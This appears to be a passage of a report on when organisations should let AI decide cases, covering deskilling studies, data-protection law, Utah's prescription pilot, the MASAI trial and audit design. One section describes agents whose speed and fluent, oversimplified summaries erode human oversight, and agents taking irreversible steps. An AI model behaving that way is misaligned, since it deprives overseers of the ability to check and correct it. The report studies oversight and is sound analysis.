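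Later studies haven't confirmed a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, though they had also had many months to learn.

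These results don't directly contradict the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, so the effect may be real but temporary. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors is also wide enough to include a fall of about five points.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that detection without AI held up over three years at one Japanese centre. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI. It suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was observational, so undetected differences between the groups could also explain the gap. Still, a rising overall detection rate can hide a fall in the detection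 of dangerous growths.

Experiments outside medicine show short-term effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI that could supply the answers to fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the second experiment, participants who had been given the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The first experiment found a wider gap, 57% compared with 74%, but its exclusion rules had probably removed more weak participants from the control group than from the AI group.

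The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst in the second experiment, at 65%. But they chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and pay didn't depend on getting problems right. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like these don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. Another result may be more useful to managers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI help overstated how well they later did alone. An insurer therefore can't judge from how well its handlers work with the AI whether they could manage without it.

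### Agents and their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make people worse at overseeing them. An agent carries out many steps faster than a person can follow, so approving its requests becomes routine. Meanwhile, the overseer does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a better system leaves its operator less prepared for the rare failure that requires a person.

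Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Oversight would then get worse even if no developer intended it.

The evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for lasting loss of skill. In the planted-command test described earlier, testers caught a much smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on. A break might restore their attention, without the practice needed to recover a lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting decline partly on users' own accounts, and they present the feedback loop as a risk rather than something they have observed.

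They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that someone can evaluate a search result at leisure, but must follow an agent's plan while the agent carries it out. This distinction is fair for live supervision, but less so for work that someone can inspect before it takes effect. Their remedies include rotating people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and choosing overseers who don't benefit from approving the agent's work.

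### When claimants learn the rule

The calculations so far assume that claims stay the same whoever decides them. Once clinics and claimants know what the AI approves, they can change what they submit. Some changes are useful, such as attaching a document that would otherwise be missing, but others only make a bad claim look like a good one.

In the earlier example, the AI approved 400 of the 1,000 bad claims and refused the other 600. If clinics learned to reword half of those 600 so that the AI approved them, its total errors would rise from 800 to 1,100. If they did this with two-thirds, the total would be 1,200, the same as for the staff. These totals leave out any new bad claims that clinics submit because the trick works. The insurer can't predict the increase from tests on past claims, because clinics wrote those claims before they knew the rule.

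People can fool claims handlers too, but a trick that works on one handler may fail with another. If an AI gives the same answer to the same claim every time, a clinic can resubmit a claim with small changes until the AI approves it, then reuse the wording. One successful wording can therefore produce hundreds of errors, which is another way for errors to become correlated. The wording may also work on other insurers that use the same system.

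Each of these approvals can look sound. The AI's confidence is high because the claim resembles valid ones, and the handler sees no reason in the file to object. The pattern appears only when someone compares claims and notices, say, the same paragraph in forty files from one clinic.

Keeping the rule secret would slow this down, but honest claimants would find it harder to correct their mistakes, and some have a legal right to an explanation. The insurer can instead rely more on facts that are hard to fake, such as a hospital's confirmation of treatment. It can also send a random share of claims to staff, however confident the AI is, so that no wording guarantees approval.

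### Taking authority back

The insurer can cancel its rule in a day but can't undo every decision made under it, because a claimant may already have gone without treatment after a wrongful refusal. The problem is worse for AI agents that act on their own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shut-offs and rollbacks may not work when agents act in unfamiliar situations or take steps that nobody can reverse.

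*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute among AI leaders in November 2026. According to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that he often favours letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, but opposes letting it govern society. An organisation can normally take a task back from an AI, but an AI that governed society might control the process for removing it.

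Taking back a task requires people who can still do it. The insurer may have cut its claims staff or moved them to other work, and those who remain may be out of practice. Suppose the manager discovers halfway through a bad year that the AI is wrong on 16.1% of claims. If staff still err on 12%, giving them the remaining 5,000 claims avoids about 200 errors. But if lack of practice has raised their error rate to 18%, the switch adds about 95 errors. The manager would then be right to keep using a malfunctioning AI, because the original rule had made the staff even less accurate.

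As a precaution, the insurer could have staff decide some claims without the AI every year, as both van de Sande and Mitchell and their colleagues recommend for keeping skills up. Doing this for 500 claims would cost $10,000 in staff time and cause about 20 extra errors a year. If it kept the staff's error rate at 12%, they could take over from the AI halfway through the one bad year in ten, which would avoid about 20 errors a year on average. The errors caused and avoided would roughly cancel out, leaving the cost of staff time. The practice becomes worthwhile if bad years do extra damage, as in the licence example, or if the insurer also uses those 500 claims to check how accurate its staff still are.

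## Meeting the legal duties owed to individuals

The deference rule whose errors do the least harm may still be illegal. Some laws let people bring a claim over a decision made about them, and someone the AI wrongly refused can do so however accurate the AI is overall. Other laws list categories of AI use and impose duties on the organisations that build or run those systems, whether or not anyone complains. An insurer, for example, can comply with one kind of law while breaking the other.

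### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

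Article 22(1) of the GDPR is worded as a right, but it also restricts policies. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that it is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody invokes it.

Health data has extra protection. An automated decision can use it only with explicit consent, or where a law allows this for reasons of substantial public interest. Medical claims contain health data, so an EU health insurer can't let an AI decide them merely because its contracts oblige it to process claims. Article 22 also applies to decisions in a person's favor. Paying a claim can have a legal effect, so automatic approvals may need the same justification as automatic refusals.

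The 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that places people in groups with similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

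The Court disagreed. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The score had a significant effect because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the decision. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

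The ruling makes one person's right depend on a pattern across many cases. Nobody can tell from a single loan file whether a bank draws strongly on scores, and the Court set no percentage. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is not conclusive, though the blind second decisions described earlier would help show how much the score influences the outcome. A vendor whose AI recommends refusing insurance claims should want to know the result of such a test, since it could be in SCHUFA's position if the insurer's handlers nearly always follow the recommendation.

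The EU may amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to set out when automated decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from a general ban. The member states' governments resisted the change. Their first compromise text appeared to drop it, which EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) again worded the article as a right.

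On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day later that final negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its own position. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

### What counts as human involvement in the UK

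The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has already replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

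The old approach still applies to sensitive data, including health data. An organisation must have explicit consent, or the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A British lender has therefore gained much more freedom than a British health insurer.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the decision. The test for the intelligence services is weaker, because a person needs only an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A handler who approves every answer in two seconds has that opportunity, but their involvement would be hard to call meaningful.

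Government ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of case involve a person meaningfully. In the meantime, organisations have draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, opened for consultation in March. In May, the ICO reported in an impact assessment (2026) that organisations were implementing meaningful involvement inconsistently.

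The draft also covers decisions that matter greatly to some people and little to others, such as freezing a bank account. According to Inside Privacy, the draft encourages organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can accurately identify who will be seriously affected. The insurer has the same problem when it sorts routine claims from unusual ones.

### Laws that list uses of AI

The EU's AI Act begins with categories, and its high-risk list covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance, and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and services, including health care. AI that a private insurer uses only to decide claims does not seem to be on the list, even though a wrongly refused claim could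 hurt a customer more than a slightly higher premium.

The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

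The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives a date of 2 August 2028. A lender in the EU must comply with Article 22 now, but has until December 2027 to prepare for the oversight duties.

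The AI Act also gives people the right to ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output of a system on its high-risk list, if the decision affects them significantly and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because of that list, the right covers fewer systems than Article 22, but it can apply when a person made the final decision.

In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies how to handle "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver. The guidance doesn't bind private companies.

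These rules treat a human reviewer very differently:

| Rule | What it governs | Does adding a reviewer avoid the rule? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions about individuals | Yes, if the reviewer has real influence | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| UK Act | Solely automated decisions about individuals | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | In force since 5 February 2026 |
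| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses | No | Duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US federal guidance | Agencies' high-impact uses | No | Issued in April 2025, with a year to comply |

The first two rules let an organisation reduce its legal work by adding a reviewer, while the other two require human oversight in addition to other duties.

### Automatic approval, human refusal

One compromise in American health insurance is to let AI approve care but leave refusals to clinicians. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health plans and insurers may use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The law also requires insurers to review the tool's performance periodically, so it regulates the overall use of the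 tool as well as individual refusals.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses the same division in its WISeR model, which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help check requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or misuse, such as certain skin substitutes and knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules.

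To see whether this asymmetry makes sense, suppose the insurer's AI decides all 10,000 claims. As before, it approves 9,000, 400 of them wrongly, and refuses 1,000, 400 of them wrongly. A clinician's review costs $100. Clinicians reverse 70% of the wrong decisions they review and 15% of the right ones. A wrong payment costs $4,000, and a wrong refusal costs $2,000 when the insurer counts the claimant's loss.

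| | Clinicians review refusals | Clinicians review approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors corrected | 280 | 280 |
| Right answers spoiled | 90 | 1,290 |
| Cost of review | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Net benefit | $100,000 | −$2,360,000 |

In this example, it is worthwhile for clinicians to review the AI's refusals, but reviewing its approvals does far more harm than good. The clinicians are equally skilled at both, so the difference comes from the AI's error rates, which are 40% for refusals and only 4.4% for approvals. The usual defence of reviewing only refusals is that a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment, but this example assumes that a wrong payment does more harm.

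If the insurer counted only the $500 it loses from each wrong refusal, reviewing refusals would cost $320,000 more than it saved. The insurer would then have no financial reason to adopt the rule voluntarily, which is a good argument for requiring it by law.

A right to request a review would correct far fewer wrong refusals than requiring a clinician to look at every refusal. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, as assumed earlier, appeals would correct 40 of the 400 wrong refusals, compared with 280 under mandatory review.

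A better AI weakens the case for the asymmetry. If only 50 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, the same clinicians would correct 35 of them but wrongly overturn about 143 correct refusals. Review would then pay for itself only if a wrong refusal cost more than about $19,000. Losing timely cancer treatment could easily cost a patient that much, but a refused bill for a few physiotherapy sessions would not. California's law applies to both, which makes it easy to enforce but probably too strict for small bills.

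Approvals can also harm patients. An unnecessary knee operation costs money and carries medical risks, and a rule that makes refusals slower and more expensive than approvals encourages insurers to approve doubtful requests. Medicare's model encourages refusals instead, because the technology companies receive a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. If a company earned 10% of a $4,000 payment that Medicare didn't make, it would lose $400 each time its clinicians corrected a refusal to an approval. Medicare adjusts the companies' pay for measured quality, which should reduce this incentive but not remove it.

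The asymmetry also fails if clinicians sign whatever the AI recommends. In that case, the insurer could still tell every refused patient that a doctor made the decision.

### Does a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that this is a general problem. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

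Green objects that each approach depends on something people rarely do well. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most controversial government systems, because an official already makes the final decision, and they encourage agencies to add a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if officials override predictions in the right cases, and the evidence on bail judges described earlier suggests that most judges don't. Green found no policy that defined meaningful involvement, and the UK's new Act still doesn't define it.

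Green argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the staff who operate them. Allegheny County, for example, defended its child-protection algorithm by saying that it would have few if any unintended bad effects because workers were willing to use their discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on the grounds that judges could decide how much weight to give them.

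Green would regulate the decision to adopt an algorithm instead of relying on the person who handles each case. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the task. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. If a system violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, human oversight could not make it acceptable.

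The most serious reply to Green is that, without the oversight rule, officials might have run the same systems with nobody watching. Green's examples show officials using human discretion to defend algorithms, but not that they would otherwise have abandoned the algorithms. Even a weak reviewer can help when a system breaks down, as Allegheny County's workers did when a fault produced wrong scores. Green acknowledges that result and also rejects simply removing people, so the reply is mainly an argument against repealing oversight rules before something better replaces them.

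Someone who can hear a complaint, explain a refusal and take responsibility for it may also be valuable, even if they rarely make the decision more accurate. This is a reason to make a person available to claimants, but not to have one approve thousands of files that nobody has questioned.

Public approval could legitimise a bad algorithm even more effectively than a token reviewer does. The public would need error rates to judge the agency's justification, and even a sound justification could become false as the cases or the AI changed.

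These replies don't undermine Green's demand for evidence, and an organisation could adopt it without the rest of the proposal. In the example above, clinicians who reverse 70% of wrong refusals and 15% of right ones would pass, while clinicians who sign everything would fail. Current US guidance partly meets this demand by requiring agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it, but it doesn't make them wait for public approval.

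### Are people owed individual judgement?

Some people would object to an automated refusal even if it were more accurate than a human one, because they want a decision about themselves rather than about people like them. Green describes a long-standing principle that government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, and cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. SB 1120 puts a related idea into law by requiring an AI tool to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and prohibiting it from basing its determination solely on data about a group.

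In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer challenged the contrast between individual and statistical judgement, arguing that judgements that seem to be about one individual also rest on generalisations. A claims handler who distrusts an invoice because of its odd stamp is relying on what odd stamps have meant before. Even Meehl's broken leg matters only because people with broken legs tend to stay at home. Like SCHUFA, a loan officer places borrowers in groups, but less openly, because the officer doesn't write the groups down.

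This is a convincing reply to the claim that only people can treat others as individuals, but it doesn't make all generalisations equally good. German law, for instance, forbids credit scores based only on address data, and a borrower with a perfect repayment record can fairly object to a score that ignores that record. But that objection is about which facts the decision uses, and an AI that reads the whole file may meet it better than a hurried handler who doesn't read it all.

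A stronger argument for human judgement is that some questions are not predictions. Suppose a claimant misses a deadline because her husband has just died. An audit can't establish whether the insurer should excuse her, because the answer depends on how strict the deadline ought to be. Schauer could reply that an insurer that excuses her should also excuse the next claimant in her position, so a new rule soon replaces the individual judgement. But someone still has to decide the first case and be answerable for it.

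A right to a human decision on every claim would hurt the claimants themselves, adding 630 errors a year among the routine claims alone. Green cites Aziz Huq for the view that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, and those extra errors are one reason it might be. A claimant who didn't yet know which claims would go wrong could sensibly prefer the AI, as long as she could bring new facts or a plea for leniency to a person with the power to change the result.

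The GDPR and the UK Act already come close to this by giving people the right to human intervention and the right to contest a decision. Under both, however, the claimant has to ask, so an insurer that takes the duty seriously would use the refusal letter to explain the reason and name someone who can reverse the decision.

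## Piloting, auditing and revising the rule

A lawful rule can still rest on wrong estimates, because the insurer worked out its error rates from past claims. It can limit the damage by giving the AI authority in four stages:

| Stage | Who decides | What the insurer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Staff, who don't see the AI's answers | How often staff and the AI are right on the same new claims |
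| Full review | A handler, who checks each of the AI's answers before it takes effect | Whether the system works with real claimants, and what reviewers change |
| Sampled review | The AI, with staff checking a random share of its answers afterwards | The AI's error rate when its answers take effect unchecked |
| Monitoring | The AI, with regular audits and set conditions for withdrawal | Whether the error rate has changed |

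Shadow running is the safest stage because the AI's mistakes affect nobody. Suppose the insurer runs the AI in the background on 1,000 claims. If the AI is right on 92% and staff on 88%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 180 claims. When they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so an auditor who checks only those claims would find the AI right on about 110 and staff on about 70. If the two were equally good, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The auditor should also check some of the claims on which staff and the AI agreed, since both will be wrong on about ten of them.

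Shadow running can't show how handlers will use the AI's answers or how claimants will react to the rule. The insurer can learn this only once the answers affect decisions on claims.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew their prescriptions for $4. The system, from the company Doctronic, covers about 190 medicines. It can't start a treatment, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs. The state has agreed not to enforce some licensing rules while the company tests the system.

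The signed contract for the pilot, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires physicians to review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients in total before any prescription is issued, and for the next 1,000 patients after theirs are issued. Physicians then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Many accounts describe a much stricter rule, in which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. These include the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

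The contract's list sorts the medicines into nine classes, so the reported rule would require 2,250 early checks, compared with 250 under the written rule. The written rule would give each class about 28 checks on average, and blood thinners, which are only five of the medicines, might get very few. Officials can amend the plan in writing, so they may have adopted the stricter rule later.

Reaching 250 hasn't been enough to end the first phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from the state's licensing division and AI office, says Doctronic must first show consistent safety. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

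Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When they wanted more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations, and the company has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors.

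That figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only cases where the first had not agreed, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If second physicians had also checked the approved renewals and questioned 6% of them, the AI and both physicians would have agreed on only about 86% of cases. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison, reporting that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

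Even that comparison has a gap, because the physicians judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, yet the contract's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine whose safe use requires blood tests.

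The latest figures cover January to September, and Nonalgorithmic takes them from an October report by the broadcaster KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If the reviewed renewals were those the AI completed, these 13 cases make up more than 2% of them. Once physicians check only 5% to 10% of renewals, most such cases would go unreviewed.

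Doctronic's own physicians produced the agreement figures, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing them for the state. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefits. The state has since removed one drug from the list.

The plan's weakest part is its conditions for moving forward or stopping. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and the contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but its benchmarks include no numbers. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the pilot and asking the state to suspend it. Neither they nor state officials could point to an agreed figure that the pilot had met or missed,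 and officials refused the request on the grounds that physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

Utah has nevertheless since approved similar pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three more companies: Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion's pilot also begins with an audit of the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

### What 250 clean checks can prove

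Suppose that physicians check 250 renewals and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so at 95% confidence the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A convenient approximation for *n* clean checks is 3/*n*:

| Checks without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 28 | 10% |
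| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row is the average number of checks per drug class under Utah's written rule. The third row is the total for the first two phases. That total would be good evidence that ordinary mistakes are uncommon, but not that deadly mistakes are. At 100,000 renewals a year, an error rate of 0.24% would mean 240 errors a year.

To rule out a severe harm that occurs in more than one renewal in 10,000, physicians would need to check about 30,000 renewals and find no such harm. The programme completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or about 800 a year, so a 10% sample would provide about 80 checks a year. At that pace, 30,000 checks would take more than three centuries. A programme of this size can't establish the rate of rare harms by sampling its own cases, so it has to test for them directly, for instance by giving the AI invented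 patients with dangerous drug combinations.

The limits in the table also hold only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, the limit after 250 clean checks doubles to 2.4%. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that the testers stopped, it would be almost 9%. An organisation therefore needs to know its reviewers' catch rate before it can interpret a clean record.

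### Randomising the rule itself

Scoring an AI's answers one by one tests the AI but doesn't show how well the rule works, because the rule also changes how carefully people look, how much time they have and which cases reach them. That is why comparing days with and without the AI could mislead the Polish clinics described earlier. To measure the rule's whole effect, an organisation has to randomly assign cases to the new rule or the old one, then compare what happens to the people affected.

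The best example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms (breast X-rays). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

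The researchers checked for harm before the trial was complete. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was enough to show that detection had not fallen.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final analysis in January 2026. It counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. The table combines those rates, as given in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), with the detection and workload figures in *European Cancer Prevention Organization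 on cancer screening*:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The rule cut the reading workload by 44%, from 2 readings per mammogram to about 1.12, so roughly one mammogram in eight had a second reader.

Each group had about 53,000 women. Radiologists with the AI found roughly 74 more cancers than those without it, but there were only slightly fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), and chance could easily produce that difference. The trial met its goal of showing that the new rule was not worse by more than a set margin.

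If all 74 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the control group should have had far more than 11 additional interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may turn up in the control group at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which the cancer prevention panel takes as a sign of real benefit.

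Nobody could have answered these questions by counting the AI's correct scores. The trial measured the complete rule, including what radiologists did with the scores and marks. Because it tested all the parts together, it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of having fewer readers.

### What MASAI leaves open about AI alone

A radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so the results are evidence for using AI to allocate human readers, not for letting it clear women by itself. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, suggests the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload.

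The evidence on using AI alone comes from old records. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined what would have happened if no radiologist had read mammograms with scores of 1 to 5. Radiologists would have had 54% fewer examinations to read, in a sample with unusually many cancers. Screening would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found (1.6%) and avoided 38.7% of the false alarms.

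The same low scores included 24.3% of the interval cancers. Radiologists had already missed those, so sending the women home based on the AI's scores would not have added to the number of missed cancers. But it would have removed any chance that a radiologist with more time would find them.

If 1.6% of screen-detected cancers in MASAI's population had low AI scores, letting the AI clear women with low scores would miss about one cancer per 10,000 women screened. A trial would need around ten million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A screening programme could learn more by having radiologists read a random sample of the mammograms the AI had cleared, though that sample would also need to be very large.

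### Randomising an insurer's rule

The insurer could copy MASAI by having a computer randomly assign each routine claim to be decided by the AI or by staff. If the true error rates are 5% for the AI and 12% for staff, auditing about 245 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing AI alone at 5% with some form of human review at 4% would require about 6,700 audited claims in each group, more than the insurer's routine claims could supply in a year. The insurer may have to choose between two such similar rules based on cost.

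A trial that randomises individual claims can miss slow effects. If the same handlers work under both rules and gradually lose skill, their decisions get worse in both groups, so the comparison won't show the decline. To detect this, the insurer would have to assign each team to one rule for a year or more.

This takes more data because errors within a team are correlated. If each team handles 500 claims and the correlation is 0.01, 10,000 claims carry only as much information as about 1,700 independent ones.

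### When to raise the alarm

Suppose the trial goes well and the AI now decides every claim, with an error rate of 8%. Each quarter, an auditor draws 400 of its decisions at random and establishes the correct answers. The auditor expects 32 errors, and the insurer raises an alarm at 42 or more. The chance of an alarm depends on the true error rate:

| AI's true error rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
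| 8% (no change) | 4.5% |
| 10% | about 40% |
| 12% | 84% |
| 16.1% | over 99% |

A rise to 12% is the most important one to catch, because the AI would then err as often as staff do and would have lost its advantage. The last row shows the bad year from the earlier example, which this audit would almost certainly reveal in its first quarter. An audit of only 100 claims, with a similarly low false-alarm rate, would catch a rise to 12% less than a third of the time.

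Frequent audits catch problems sooner but produce more false alarms. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 17% with four audits and about 42% with twelve. Twelve audits would also require the auditor to check almost half of all claims. With quarterly audits, however, if the error rate rises to 12% at the start of a quarter, about 100 extra errors occur before anyone sees the audit result.

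The insurer should decide how it will respond to an alarm before the AI takes over. One alarm could send the claims back to full review while the manager looks for the cause, provided that reviewers have shown they can catch errors. Two alarms in a row could return the claims to staff. The insurer should stop the AI without waiting for an audit after even one serious mistake, such as refusing urgent cancer treatment that the policy plainly covers.

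Setting these conditions early also helps protect them from being dropped when the AI performs well. Bara describes a paradox in which better AI makes oversight both harder to justify and more necessary. Bara's framework therefore sets measurable criteria for moving between the levels of autonomy described earlier, and requires a named human owner for everything the AI produces. The framework has not been tested in the field. The insurer could easily adopt the ownership requirement by naming the person who must act on an alarm.

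### Keeping some cases for people

The withdrawal condition compares the AI with staff, so the insurer needs a current error rate for both. The staff's 12% will go out of date once the AI decides everything. The insurer can update it by auditing the 500 claims a year that staff would decide without the AI to stay in practice, as suggested earlier. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. The AI can answer the same claims in the background, which lets the insurer repeat the shadow comparison each year.

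The insurer needs to choose those claims at random. If staff receive only the claims with low-confidence AI predictions, their error rate will look high because those claims are hard, and the insurer won't learn how well staff would do on the others.

The insurer could avoid the extra errors that handlers make on these claims by recording their decisions but acting on the AI's. However, handlers who know that their decisions don't affect the outcome may put less effort into them.

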